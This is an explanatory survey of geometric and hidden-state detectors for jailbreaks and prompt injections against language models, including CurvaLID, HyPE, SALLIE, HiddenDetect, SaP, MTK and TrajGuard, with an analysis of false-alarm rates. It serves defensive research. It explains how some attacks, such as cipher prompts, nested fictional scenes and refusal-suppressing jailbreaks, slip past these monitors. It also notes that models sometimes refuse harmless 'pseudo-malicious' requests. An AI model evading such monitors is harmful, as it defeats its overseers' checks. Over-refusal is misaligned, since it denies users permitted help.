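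Fluent attacks are harder to detect this way. Their text is predictable, so this research gives no reason to expect an unusually crooked path. Attacks written by a language model might even have straighter paths than human prompts. When Hosseini and Fedorenko gave GPT2-XL the first three tokens of each of 5,815 sentences and had it generate the next seven, the model's versions had straighter paths than the human originals. The model always chose its most probable next token and then processed its own text, so the effect may be smaller for attacks that one model writes and another processes.

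Ordinary features of a text also affect the path. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) found that paths briefly straighten at the ends of sentences. A prompt of many short sentences could therefore have a different average sharpness of turn from one long sentence on the same subject, whatever its intent.

None of these results applies directly to TextCurv, which uses a different formula on vectors from a different kind of network. But they mean that the research on straightening can't be cited as support for TextCurv, even though both use the word "curvature".

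### The measured values

Yung and colleagues compared the average TextCurv of their benign and adversarial prompts with five public encoders. The percentages give the increase from benign to adversarial:

| Encoder | First layer, benign to adversarial | Increase | Second layer, benign to adversarial | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.626 to 0.881 | 41% | 0.325 to 0.446 | 37% |
| GPT-2 | 0.805 to 1.11 | 38% | 0.389 to 0.546 | 40% |
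| BERT | 0.428 to 0.590 | 38% | 0.199 to 0.264 | 33% |
| XLNet | 0.296 to 0.431 | 46% | 0.199 to 0.264 | 33% |
| DistilBERT | 0.386 to 0.557 | 44% | 0.225 to 0.322 | 43% |

The adversarial average is at least 30% higher in every row, so the result doesn't depend on one encoder. The second-layer figures for BERT and XLNet are identical to three decimal places, which is unlikely for two different encoders and probably a copying error, but the other rows are enough to support the conclusion. But all five encoders processed the same prompts, so the table can't show whether the difference would hold for other collections of attacks.

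Most of the difference arises in the convolutional network. On the raw word embeddings, before the network processes them, TextCurv averages 4.91 for benign prompts and 5.42 for adversarial ones, an increase of about 10%, although the paper reports 13%. TextCurv also depends on the lengths of the vectors, so the raw values being larger than those in the table doesn't mean that the raw path turns more sharply.

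The same problem affects comparisons between encoders. BERT's adversarial average in the first layer (0.590) is lower than RoBERTa's benign average (0.626). Even two networks that make identical predictions can have different TextCurv values. Doubling all the weights and biases in the first layer and halving the weights that the second layer applies to its output would leave the predictions unchanged but double the first layer's TextCurv. Differences in TextCurv are therefore meaningful only within one trained network, and a threshold from one network can't be reused in another.

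Attacks also scored higher than benign prompts in the experiment where GPT-4o had reordered the attacks. The averages were 0.813 for attacks and 0.644 for benign prompts in the first layer, and 0.425 and 0.341 in the second, increases of about 26% and 25%. These increases are smaller than in the main experiment, but the mix of attacks was also different, so the rewording may not be the reason. This experiment is the best evidence that TextCurv responds to more than gibberish. It is weaker evidence that TextCurv responds to word order, because GPT-4o reworded only the attacks. A more direct test would have been to scramble the benign prompts, whose scores should rise if TextCurv measures disruption in the flow of meaning.

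### What the difference might reflect

These averages don't show whether adversarial prompts turn more sharply. TextCurv multiplies an angle by a quantity that grows with the vectors' lengths. With RoBERTa, the 41% increase in the first layer could come entirely from larger angles, or entirely from adversarial vectors being 41% longer. The adversarial vectors could plausibly be longer, because the network learned only from benign prompts and may respond unusually strongly to unfamiliar input. The paper gives only the combined score, not the separate averages for angle and length that would show how much each contributed.

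Prompt length could also contribute. The paper doesn't state whether the average includes the padding that brings every prompt to a standard length. If it does, the repeated filler would normally add a long run of zero angles, and a 20-word prompt padded to 200 positions would average about a tenth of what it would without padding. Long role-play jailbreaks need less padding, so they would look more curved than short questions simply because they were longer.

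Yung and colleagues checked whether the whole detector was sensitive to prompt length. When they removed all benign prompts shorter than the median of 106 characters, accuracy hardly changed, at 99.0% compared with 99.2%. The detector is therefore unlikely to be merely separating long prompts from short ones. Length could still affect TextCurv, because the detector also uses PromptLID, which could have kept accuracy high even if TextCurv became less useful.

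### Why a useful feature need not be a curvature

An input can help a classifier even without a sound geometric interpretation if its distribution differs between benign and adversarial prompts, preferably in a way that the other inputs don't already capture. TextCurv seems to meet that standard on these datasets, since adding it to PromptLID raised the detector's accuracy from about 96% to 99%. That gain doesn't depend on whether the formula is connected with Whewell's equation.

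The interpretation matters more for predicting how TextCurv will behave outside the test set. If it measured abrupt changes of meaning, it should catch any attack that combines unrelated ideas, and raise false alarms on benign prompts that jump between subjects. If it mainly measures the strength of the network's response, the false alarms should instead come from unfamiliar vocabulary or formats, and an attack in familiar language could score low however abruptly it changed subject. The theorem doesn't establish which interpretation is right, because it concerns the angle between two given vectors, not which prompts produce large angles or long vectors.

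## Detectors based on distance, region and movement between layers

CurvaLID measures dimension and curvature in vectors from a separate encoder. Other detectors use simpler measurements, such as the distance from a prompt to ordinary prompts, and most take them inside the protected model. The least demanding detector uses a single vector from an encoder, and the most demanding tracks the model's hidden states as it writes its answer.

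### Distance from harmless prompts

One approach is to learn where benign prompts lie in embedding space and flag any prompt that is too far away. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) does this with HyPE, a detector for image generators and image search. Most of the prompts HyPE should catch simply ask for sexual, violent or hateful pictures, but two of its test sets also contain prompts that an attacker has altered to get past a filter.

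HyPE measures distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the room around a point grows exponentially with distance. A circle with a radius of 5 has a circumference of about 31 on a flat plane and about 466 on a hyperbolic plane with a curvature of −1. Hyperbolic space suits hierarchies because the number of branches in a tree that keeps dividing also grows exponentially with each level, so the outer branches would soon become crowded in flat space.

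Each point is a list of coordinates *x*₀ to *x*ₙ, and the distance between two points is

$$d(x,y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\,\text{arccosh}\big(-K\langle x,y\rangle\big), \qquad \langle x,y\rangle = -x_0y_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i$$

where *K* sets how strongly the space curves and arccosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. Suppose that *K* is 1 and two points each lie 3 units from the centre, in directions at right angles to each other. In flat space they would be 4.2 units apart. In hyperbolic space they are 5.3 units apart, not much less than the 6 units of a detour through the centre. The shortest route therefore runs close to the centre, much as the route between two leaves of a tree runs through the branch they share.

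HyPE's rule is to flag a prompt if its distance from the centre exceeds a radius *R*. The centre is fixed, so *R* is the only number that HyPE learns. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}R^2 + \frac{1}{n\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\; d_i - R\big)$$

where *d_i* is the distance from the centre to the *i*-th of *n* benign training prompts. The first term favours a small region, and the second penalises every benign prompt left outside. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the share left outside is *νR*. With the chosen *ν* of 0.0325, that is about 3% for each unit of radius. The paper describes *ν* the other way round, as if a small value removed the penalty, but in the formula a small value increases it.

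Maljkovic and colleagues emphasise that HyPE trains only on benign prompts, but this is true of its radius, not its encoder. The encoder comes from HySAC, an earlier model trained on matched pairs of safe and unsafe images and captions. HySAC tends to place unsafe text farther from the centre, so much of the separation between harmful and benign prompts exists before HyPE learns anything. The results therefore don't show that harmful prompts are naturally outliers among benign ones.

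Maljkovic and colleagues report results mainly as F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful) and recall (the true positive rate), so it is high only if both are high. HyPE's F1 was 0.98 on new prompts from the same dataset as its training prompts. It was 0.78 on SneakyPrompt, a set that pairs harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, and almost a third of the prompts HyPE flagged there were harmless. HyPE let through 99% of a large set of ordinary image captions. It caught 99% of one collection of harmful prompts but only 66% of another.

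HyPE's F1 was 0.96 on one set of altered prompts and 0.80 on the other. The higher score is less impressive than it looks because the attack used for that set tries to give a prompt nearly the same embedding as an openly harmful one, using the same encoder as HyPE. A successful attack therefore produces an embedding that HyPE already flags. The other attack replaces sensitive words to get past a word filter, and HyPE missed a third of those prompts.

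### Why an attack might increase distance

In HyPE, training created the distance between safe and unsafe text. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GeoDetect* that attacks create distance without such training. They study models such as CLIP and ALBEF, which represent images and captions in related embeddings. Their attacks change an image's pixels very slightly, and sometimes one token of the caption, so that the model mislabels the image or retrieves the wrong match. These attacks closely resemble the adversarial images that Ma and colleagues studied, and are not jailbreaks.

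GeoDetect compares an embedding with clean ones in four ways: the average distance to its nearest neighbours, its LID, the density of the data around it, and its Mahalanobis distance. This last measure counts distance in units of the data's own spread:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Here *μ* is the average clean embedding, and the matrix *Σ* describes how much clean embeddings vary in each direction. If they typically vary by 10 units along one axis and 1 unit along another, a point 5 units from the average scores 0.5 if it lies along the first axis and 5 if it lies along the second. A small shift can therefore get a high score if it is in a direction in which clean embeddings vary little.

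The theory behind GeoDetect assumes that clean embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and that they lie within a small distance *α* of a lower-dimensional surface. It also assumes that clean and adversarial embeddings both follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, at least locally. Finally, it assumes that the attacker makes the adversarial distribution as different as possible from the clean one, and that this moves embeddings at least a distance *γ* from the surface, where *γ* is more than three times *α*. The theorem is that, under these assumptions, an adversarial embedding is farther on average from a random clean embedding than its unaltered version was.

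Hasanebrahimi and colleagues checked some of this and found that clean embeddings in these models were indeed concentrated in a few directions, more so than in an ordinary image classifier. In CLIP, attacks also shifted embeddings into directions that clean images seldom use.

But an embedding can leave the surface without increasing its average distance from clean embeddings. Suppose clean points are spread evenly along a line from −10 to 10. A point at the end of the line is 10 units from the others on average, while a point 1 unit above the middle is only about 5.2 units from them. The paper's formula for the best attack shrinks the embedding towards the origin, most strongly in the directions where clean data vary most. If clean embeddings surrounded the origin, this would move the attacked embedding towards their centre. CLIP's embeddings instead lie in a narrow cone to one side of the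 origin, so shrinking can move an embedding away from them. The theorem's conclusion therefore seems to depend on where the data lie as well as on the stated assumptions.

In the experiments, the effect also depended on the attack. On a version of CLIP, all four measures had AUROCs between 0.97 and 1.00 for two attacks on five image datasets. ALBEF adds a later stage that fuses image and text. When the attack targeted ALBEF's image embedding, neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.99 on ImageNet photographs, but when it targeted the fused embedding, the AUROC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. On TCL, a similar model, the AUROC was as low as 0.33 for image search, meaning the attacked images tended to lie closer to their neighbours than clean ones did.

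A likely reason is that neighbour distance uses only the image encoder's output, whereas this attack targets a later stage. LID, which GeoDetect computes at several layers, including the fused ones, did better in both cases, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.85. However, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues calibrated the LID classifier on 80% of the clean and attacked images and tested it on the rest, so it had also trained on examples of the same attack.

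### Neighbours among hidden states

A detector that works inside the protected model can ask which known prompts the model represents similarly. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, built such a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, in text or in images. It works in four steps:

1. The model processes the prompt once, without writing an answer, and the detector takes the last token's hidden state at each layer in a chosen range.
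2. At each of these layers, it finds the nearest reference prompts by cosine.
3. It calculates the share of these neighbours that are attacks.
4. It averages the shares over the layers and flags the prompt if the average reaches a threshold.

For text prompts to Phi-3.5, a small open model from Microsoft, the detector uses five neighbours, the first 16 layers and a threshold of 0.65. If it used only three layers, and four, three and five of the five neighbours in those layers were attacks, the shares of attacks would be 0.8, 0.6 and 1. Their average, 0.8, is above the threshold, so the detector would flag the prompt.

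SALLIE can give a prompt a high score in any part of the space where known attacks are common, so attacks don't have to be outliers or form a single group to be detected. It relies on a large labelled collection of about 45,000 benign examples and 20,000 attacks, and it will miss a new kind of attack whose neighbours are benign.

Azov and colleagues set the thresholds to flag at most 0.1% of benign examples in a validation set, then tested the detector on about 1,000 benign examples and 1,550 attacks. F1 was 0.87 with Phi-3.5, 0.84 with Gemma-3 and 0.52 with SmolVLM2, the smallest of the three models. The researchers also asked GPT-4.1-Mini, a commercial language model, to classify each input, and its F1 was 0.93.

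The error rates changed a lot between validation and test. With Phi-3.5, the detector missed 3% of text attacks in validation but 39% of text jailbreaks and 32% of text injections in the test. With Gemma-3, it flagged 6% of benign text prompts, 60 times the intended maximum. The Gemma-3 version also caught 99% of the malicious images from one source and none of the 140 from another, while the Phi-3.5 version caught every image from both. The hidden states clearly contain useful information, but a threshold that works on one collection can fail on another.

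### A refusal direction

A detector can look for one expected effect of harmful prompts, instead of storing thousands of examples. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that a model is inclined to refuse. A language model chooses its next token by multiplying its final hidden state by a matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. HiddenDetect applies the same matrix to earlier layers to estimate which tokens score highest at each one.

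The detector compares these scores with a refusal vector, which has a 1 for tokens typical of refusals, such as "sorry", "unable" and "cannot", and a 0 for every other token. The researchers chose the tokens by collecting a model's replies to harmful prompts and adding refusal words that ranked among the top five at any layer.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, "sorry", "cannot", "sure" and "the", so the refusal vector is (1, 1, 0, 0). If a layer's scores are (3, 2, 0, 1), their cosine with the refusal vector is 0.94. If they are (0, 1, 3, 2), it is 0.19. The first set of scores points towards refusal and the second towards compliance.

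Jiang and colleagues use a small set of safe and unsafe prompts to choose the layers. At each layer, they subtract the average cosine for the safe prompts from the average for the unsafe ones. They keep the range from the first to the last layer where this gap is larger than at the model's final layer. A prompt's score is the area under its curve of cosines over that range.

HiddenDetect relies on a refusal signal, but jailbreaks are designed to prevent refusal. Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreaks produced a weaker refusal signal than direct harmful requests, and that the signal peaked in later layers. Attacks whose signal peaked later also succeeded more often. HiddenDetect therefore depends on attacks failing to remove all of the signal, and the most effective attacks may leave the least of it.

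In the original tests of HiddenDetect on models that accept images, its average AUROC was 0.92 for LLaVA, 0.90 for CogVLM and 0.83 for Qwen-VL. The best of seven other methods scored 0.80, 0.78 and 0.72. Zhang and colleagues, who compared several detectors with their own, found similar values for HiddenDetect on two image models but more variable ones on text-only models. Over ten jailbreak methods, its average AUROC ranged from 0.58 on Llama-3-8B to 0.90 on Vicuna-7B. For one attack on Llama-3-8B it was 0.09, so benign prompts nearly always produced a stronger refusal signal than the jailbreaks did. This is the expected result of an attack that is very good at suppressing refusals.

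### A region with flat faces

A single direction may be too simple if models represent different kinds of harm differently. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use several directions at once to enclose a safe region. Their method, SaP, learns a polytope, which is a region bounded by flat faces, like a cut gemstone. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) writes the rule compactly as

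$$S = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K}\{\,z : \varphi_k^{T} z \le \xi_k\,\}$$

Each vector *φ_k* gives the direction one face points, and *ξ_k* gives that face's position. A prompt counts as safe only if its representation *z* is on the inner side of all *K* faces. For example, a two-dimensional region might have the limits *x* ≤ 4, *y* ≤ 3 and *x* + *y* ≤ 6. The point (2, 2) is inside. The point (3.5, 2.8) satisfies the first two limits, but its coordinates add to 6.3, so it is outside.

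SaP takes one layer's hidden state at the end of the text and passes it through a small learned network before applying the rule. The faces are flat in the network's output, but the boundary they form can be curved in the space of the original hidden states. Training on texts labelled safe or unsafe pushes the safe ones inside every face by a margin and each unsafe one outside at least one face.

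The argument for a polytope comes from decision problems with limits on expected harm. If two behaviours both stay within the limits, choosing between them at random does too, because the expected harm of the mixture is an average of the two. Safe behaviours therefore form a convex region. This doesn't show that the average of two safe hidden states is safe or corresponds to any text. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that models represent many concepts as directions, which more directly supports flat faces.

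The polytope shape didn't improve detection. SaP's test accuracy was 91% on Llama2-7B, 91% on Ministral-8B and 84% on Qwen2-1.5B, while an ordinary neural classifier with the same number of parameters reached 97%, 93% and 88%. Chen and colleagues value the polytope for other reasons. Individual faces tend to respond to different kinds of harm, so the face a hidden state violates can indicate which kind is present. The operator can also use the region to correct the model. If a hidden state leaves the region during an answer, a program can make a small change that moves it back inside.

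These accuracy figures are for attack methods that SaP had seen in training. Chen and colleagues took the three most effective attack methods for each model, trained SaP on 80% of the resulting prompts and tested it on the other 20%. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SaP's AUROC, averaged over ten attacks, was only 0.53 to 0.64 on four models. That comparison was meant for detectors that need no jailbreak examples, so SaP may have lacked the training data it was designed for. Even so, the gap suggests that the position of the faces depends heavily on which unsafe examples the developer supplies.

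### Changes in neighbours from layer to layer

Zhang and colleagues propose Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), a detector that uses every layer of the model but keeps only the order of a prompt's neighbours, not their distances. Its reference set contains 1,600 prompts, half benign and half openly harmful, with no jailbreaks. A quarter of the benign prompts contain words associated with harm.

At each layer, MTK ranks all the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt, using the last token's hidden state, and records how far down the list the nearest benign ones appear. A toy version with four references and three layers shows the calculation. B1 and B2 are benign, M1 and M2 are openly harmful, and the numbers are invented distances from a jailbreak:

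| Layer | B1 | B2 | M1 | M2 | Order, nearest first | Rank of nearest benign prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | M1, M2, B1, B2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | M1, B1, M2, B2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | B1, B2, M1, M2 | 1 |

The jailbreak's sequence is 3, 2, 1. An ordinary benign prompt would typically give 1, 1, 1. A detector that used only layer 3 could not tell the two apart, but the full sequences differ. Doubling all the distances at one layer would not change the ranks, so they are less sensitive than distances to differences in scale between layers.

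The real detector averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts. If all ten come first, the average is 5.5, the lowest possible value. The detector then passes the sequence to an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random values, and a sequence that is isolated after only a few splits is unusual. Zhang and colleagues train the forest only on benign sequences and set the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate.

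Despite the names "trajectory" and "kinetics", MTK is better understood as a check that a prompt has benign neighbours at every layer than as a measure of movement. The forest treats the ranks as separate numbers and ignores their order, so MTK should work just as well if the layers are shuffled in the same way for every prompt. It should also flag an openly harmful request with the sequence 3, 3, 3, which doesn't move. MTK therefore doesn't depend on which of the conflicting accounts of how jailbreaks move through the layers is right.

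Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on ten kinds of jailbreak. Its mean AUROC was 0.940 on Llama2-7B, 0.944 on Llama3-8B, 0.953 on Mistral-7B and 0.923 on Vicuna-7B. It had the best score in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack, and its lowest AUROC was 0.835. The strongest competitor, SelfDefend, which uses another language model to judge the prompt, averaged between 0.84 and 0.86.

One reason for caution about these figures is that the test jailbreaks come from harmful requests in AdvBench, a collection that also supplied part of the reference set. The references for a jailbreak may therefore have included its own original request. A further experiment suggests that this overlap made little difference. The AUROC averaged 0.885 over three benign sources when AdvBench was the only source of harmful references, and 0.884 when another collection replaced it.

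The second concern is tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried other settings on three of the attacks with Llama2-7B, and their defaults did best. The default of 800 references of each type gave an average AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.838 for 200 and 0.906 for 1,600. Replacing the isolation forest with either of two other outlier methods lowered the average to 0.814 or 0.878. If the researchers chose the defaults from these results, the main figures are somewhat too high, and an operator with a different model and reference set might get an AUROC closer to 0.85 or 0.9.

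### Changes while the model writes its answer

An attacker can hide a prompt's purpose in a story or a code, but a useful harmful answer has to state the harmful content at some point. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) therefore tracks the hidden states of the answer instead of those of the prompt. In its measurements, the hidden states of jailbreaks often overlapped with those of benign prompts at the end of the prompt, then drifted towards the harmful region as the model wrote its answer. Llama-2-7B took more than 37 tokens on average to cross the threshold, while Vicuna-7B crossed it almost at once.

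They conclude that detection from the prompt alone is inherently fragile. MTK detects many jailbreaks before the answer begins, which counts against the strongest form of this claim. Both findings can be true because prompts that overlap in their distance from two centres can still have different neighbours at each layer.

TrajGuard first locates the average benign and the average harmful instruction in eight layers of the model. For each new token of the answer, it calculates

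$$r_t = d_{\text{benign}}(h_t) - d_{\text{harmful}}(h_t)$$

where *h_t* is the token's hidden state and both distances are of the Mahalanobis kind. A positive value means that the answer is closer to the harmful centre. Single tokens are noisy, so the program averages *r* over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. It blends the result *a_t* with the previous score:

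$$p_t = \alpha\,a_t + (1-\alpha)\,p_{t-1}$$

The detector raises an alarm only when the score *p* is at or above the threshold for three tokens in a row. For example, let *α* be 0.5, the threshold 2.5 and the starting score 0. If *a* jumps to 4 and stays there, *p* rises to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and the detector raises an alarm at the fourth token. If *a* is 4 for one token and then returns to 0, *p* rises to 2 and then falls to 1 and 0.5, so there is no alarm.

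An alarm pauses the answer while a language model, by default the protected model itself, checks whether the prompt and partial answer are harmful. If it classifies them as safe, the score resets and the answer continues.

Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard on four models with 12 jailbreak methods. They report an average defence rate of 95%, but this isn't a detection rate because it includes attempts that would have failed without any defence. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 65% without a defence to about 5% with TrajGuard, so the system prevented roughly 92% of the attacks that would have worked. Qwen3Guard, a text classifier that screened only the prompts, reduced the ASR to about 8%.

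TrajGuard's advantage over text classifiers was clearest for some disguised requests. Without a defence, prompts written in a cipher succeeded 29% of the time on average. Llama Guard 3 didn't reduce this at all, Qwen3Guard reduced it to 19%, and TrajGuard reduced it to 14%. This fits the idea that the model must decode a request before it can answer, and that the meaning can then be detected in its hidden states.

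Geometry's contribution to the protection is less clear. Without the language-model judge, TrajGuard's false positive rate on harmless prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full system. A version without geometry, which consulted the judge every 40 tokens, had the same false positive rate as the full system but added 750 milliseconds to each answer instead of 190. Using the geometric score to decide when to consult the judge therefore saves time. Liu and colleagues give no ASR for either reduced version, so their comparison can't show whether the score also catches attacks that checks at regular intervals would miss.

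### What each detector needs

The main results of these detectors don't give a ranking, because they use different measures, models and attacks. Their requirements are easier to compare:

| Detector | What it reads | Examples used to build it | When it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPE | One vector from a text encoder | Benign prompts, plus safe and unsafe pairs for the encoder | Before image generation or search |
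| GeoDetect | Image embeddings, or several layers for LID | Clean and attacked images | Once the model has encoded the input |
| SALLIE | The last token's hidden state in a range of layers | About 45,000 benign examples and 20,000 attacks | Before the answer |
| HiddenDetect | The last token's hidden state in a range of layers | Refusals of harmful prompts, plus a few safe and unsafe prompts | Before the answer |
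| SaP | One hidden state from one layer | Labelled safe and unsafe texts, including attacks | Before or during the answer |
| MTK | The last token's hidden state in every layer | 800 benign and 800 openly harmful prompts | Before the answer |
| TrajGuard | Hidden states in eight layers for each token of the answer | 8,000 benign and 10,000 harmful instructions, plus jailbreaks for choosing layers | During the answer |

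Access to the model is the strictest requirement. If the model is closed, the operator can't read its hidden states and can use only the detectors that work with a separate encoder. Azov and colleagues suggest running an open model alongside the closed one and applying the detector to the open model's hidden states, but they didn't test this. Like a separate encoder, the open model wouldn't show how the protected model processes the prompt. Even with full access, the operator must refit the detector for each new model because hidden states from different models aren't comparable.

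How a detector is likely to fail depends partly on whether it needs examples of attacks. SALLIE and SaP learn from labelled attacks, so their results depend on how closely a new attack resembles those examples. MTK instead uses openly harmful requests, which are easy to find and go out of date more slowly than jailbreak techniques, but it will work poorly against an attack that doesn't resemble a harmful request at any layer. HyPE needs no harmful prompts to set its radius, but only because the encoder's developers had already used them.

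A detector that waits for part of the answer can use evidence that the prompt may not contain, though it intervenes later. TrajGuard intervened after about 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, but it took about 86 tokens, or several sentences, for DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fictional scenes. A service that shows text as the model writes it would have to hold back that much of every reply or accept that users will sometimes see the beginning of a harmful one.

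## False alarms and harmless prompts that look dangerous

In its main test, CurvaLID caught every adversarial prompt and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the benign ones. More than half of the prompts in that test were attacks. Attacks are probably much rarer on a real service, so at the same error rate, false alarms would make up a much larger share of the flagged prompts.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

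Yung and colleagues measured an error rate of 1.6% on benign prompts. Suppose a detector with that rate screens a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks. It would flag about 16,000 of the 999,900 benign prompts, so even if it caught all 100 attacks, only about 0.6% of its alarms would be real.

This percentage is the detector's precision. If *p* is the share of prompts that are attacks, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

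When *p* is tiny, nearly all alarms are false, so cutting the false positive rate (FPR) tenfold raises precision almost tenfold. If the detector already catches most attacks, catching more raises precision only slightly. In this example, the FPR would have to be about 0.01%, or one benign prompt in 10,000, for half of the alarms to be real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation for defences against impersonation. With one attack per 1,000 interactions and 90% of attacks stopped, reducing the FPR from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%.

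A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms for each attack it catches, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors meant to spot when an attacker has taken over an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it would raise 12 false alarms for each attack it caught if 2% of cases were attacks, and about 250 if 0.1% were.

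CurvaLID's false-alarm rate of 1.6% is also imprecise. The experiment used 300 prompts from each of four benign datasets, but the reported accuracy of 96.8% on one of them can't come from 300 prompts, since 290 correct answers would give 96.7% and 291 would give 97.0%. The four accuracies fit a held-out set of about 250 benign prompts with four errors. If so, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 4%, or 4,000 to 40,000 false alarms per million benign prompts. Establishing a rate below 0.01% with reasonable confidence would take about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

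### Benign prompts from new sources

A false positive rate also holds only for the kind of benign prompt it was measured on. Yung and colleagues trained CurvaLID on two of their benign datasets, Orca and MMLU, and tested it on the other two, AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. The rate rose to 5.9%. It was 3.7% on AlpacaEval and 8.1% on TruthfulQA, compared with 1.7% and 1.4% when the training data included those datasets.

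These results support the suspicion that CurvaLID partly detects unfamiliarity. It may also detect something else, since it let through more than nine in ten of the unfamiliar prompts and still caught every attack. But the test was fairly mild, because both datasets, like the training data, consist largely of plain questions and instructions.

Versions of CurvaLID that train without attack prompts don't depend on known attacks, but they raise more false alarms and miss more attacks. In place of the trained classifier that turns PromptLID and TextCurv into a verdict, Yung and colleagues tried two standard methods for finding outliers. One flagged 4.7% of benign prompts and missed 16% of attacks, and the other flagged 9% and missed about 10%.

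False alarms can increase even more when a detector moves from curated datasets to real users' prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested MTK, the detector that ranks a prompt's neighbours at every layer. They set its threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to benign prompts that people had typed into a chatbot. It flagged 24% of these with Llama-2, 12% with Llama-3, 27% with Mistral and 25% with Vicuna. One likely reason is that MTK's reference set contains 300 Dolly prompts, so other Dolly prompts tend to have benign neighbours.

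An operator can correct the FPR by setting the threshold on real traffic instead. The threshold then has to be higher, so the detector catches fewer attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues found that it then missed many jailbreaks of particular kinds, including some kinds for which the AUROC was high. They recommend reporting the share of each kind that a detector catches at a low FPR, measured on prompts like those it will receive in use.

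### Why harmless prompts can land near harmful ones

Zhang and colleagues use the term "pseudo-malicious" for harmless requests that contain words associated with harm, such as "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" Language models sometimes refuse these requests, a behavior researchers call over-refusal.

An embedding reflects a prompt's words and subject as well as its purpose, so a harmless request can lie closer to harmful requests than to most benign ones. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one that grows with violent vocabulary and one that grows with talk of cooking. An openly harmful request is at (9, 1), an ordinary recipe question at (1, 8) and the cake question at (7, 5). The cake question is 4.5 units from the harmful request and 6.7 from the recipe question, so a nearest-neighbour detector flags it.

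Hidden states don't necessarily solve the problem. HiddenDetect, for example, checks them for signs of refusal. If the protected model is mistakenly inclined to refuse the cake question, those signs will be present and the detector will find them.

Adding pseudo-malicious prompts to the detector's benign examples can prevent false alarms, but it can also let jailbreaks through. In the two-dimensional example, a new benign reference at (6, 5) would be 1 unit from the cake question, which would now pass. A jailbreak at (7, 4), perhaps a harmful request set in a kitchen scene, would also pass, because it is 1.4 units from the new reference and 3.6 from the example's harmful request, which was previously its nearest neighbour.

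### The OR-Bench comparison

Zhang and colleagues measured both the problem and the effect of the remedy. They set each detector's threshold for an FPR of 5% on ordinary prompts from Dolly, then tested it on 500 pseudo-malicious prompts and 500 jailbreaks from a GCG search. The pseudo-malicious prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection for studying over-refusal. The researchers then added OR-Bench prompts, labelled benign, to the training data of every detector except MTK, which already had 200 of them among its 800 benign references. In the table, the figures after "to" are the results with the added prompts:

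| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | OR-Bench prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 4% | 55% to 26% | 99% to 99% |
| HSF | 5% | 32% to 27% | 38% to 23% |
| Gradient Cuff | 5% | 12% to 8% | 90% to 85% |
| GradSafe | 4% | 9% to 8% | 71% to 67% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 6% to 4% | 83% to 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 6% | 4% to 2% | 95% to 81% |
| SaP | 4% | 3% to 1% | 73% to 41% |
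| MTK | 5% | 2% | 95% |

HSF is a small classifier that takes the model's last-layer hidden states as input. Gradient Cuff and GradSafe use gradients, which measure how sensitive a model's output is to small changes. SmoothLLM compares the answers the model gives to randomly altered copies of a prompt.

Zhang and colleagues say the false alarms occur because detectors rely on sensitive words and on a single view of the model's hidden states. The table only partly supports this. HSF fits the explanation, but SaP also uses a single layer, and it flagged no more OR-Bench prompts than ordinary ones. SelfDefend did worst, and it has another language model judge the prompt instead of measuring geometry. Pseudo-malicious prompts are therefore a problem for detectors in general, though some geometric detectors handle them fairly well.

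The added training prompts reduced false alarms for all seven detectors, but six of them also caught fewer jailbreaks. SaP's detection rate fell the most, from 73% to 41%. This may be because its safe region had to expand to include the new prompts and took in many jailbreaks as well, as in the cake example. Only SelfDefend caught no fewer jailbreaks than before. Its false alarms fell by more than half, though it still flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts.

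MTK has the best combination of results, but its advantage on harmless prompts is uncertain. The difference between its 2% and SaP's 3% is about five prompts out of 500, which could be chance. MTK's pseudo-malicious references also came from the same collection as the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that MTK's robustness comes from how it represents prompts and not just from its data, but they don't report its OR-Bench false positive rate without those references. It is therefore hard to tell how much the representation and the data each contributed.

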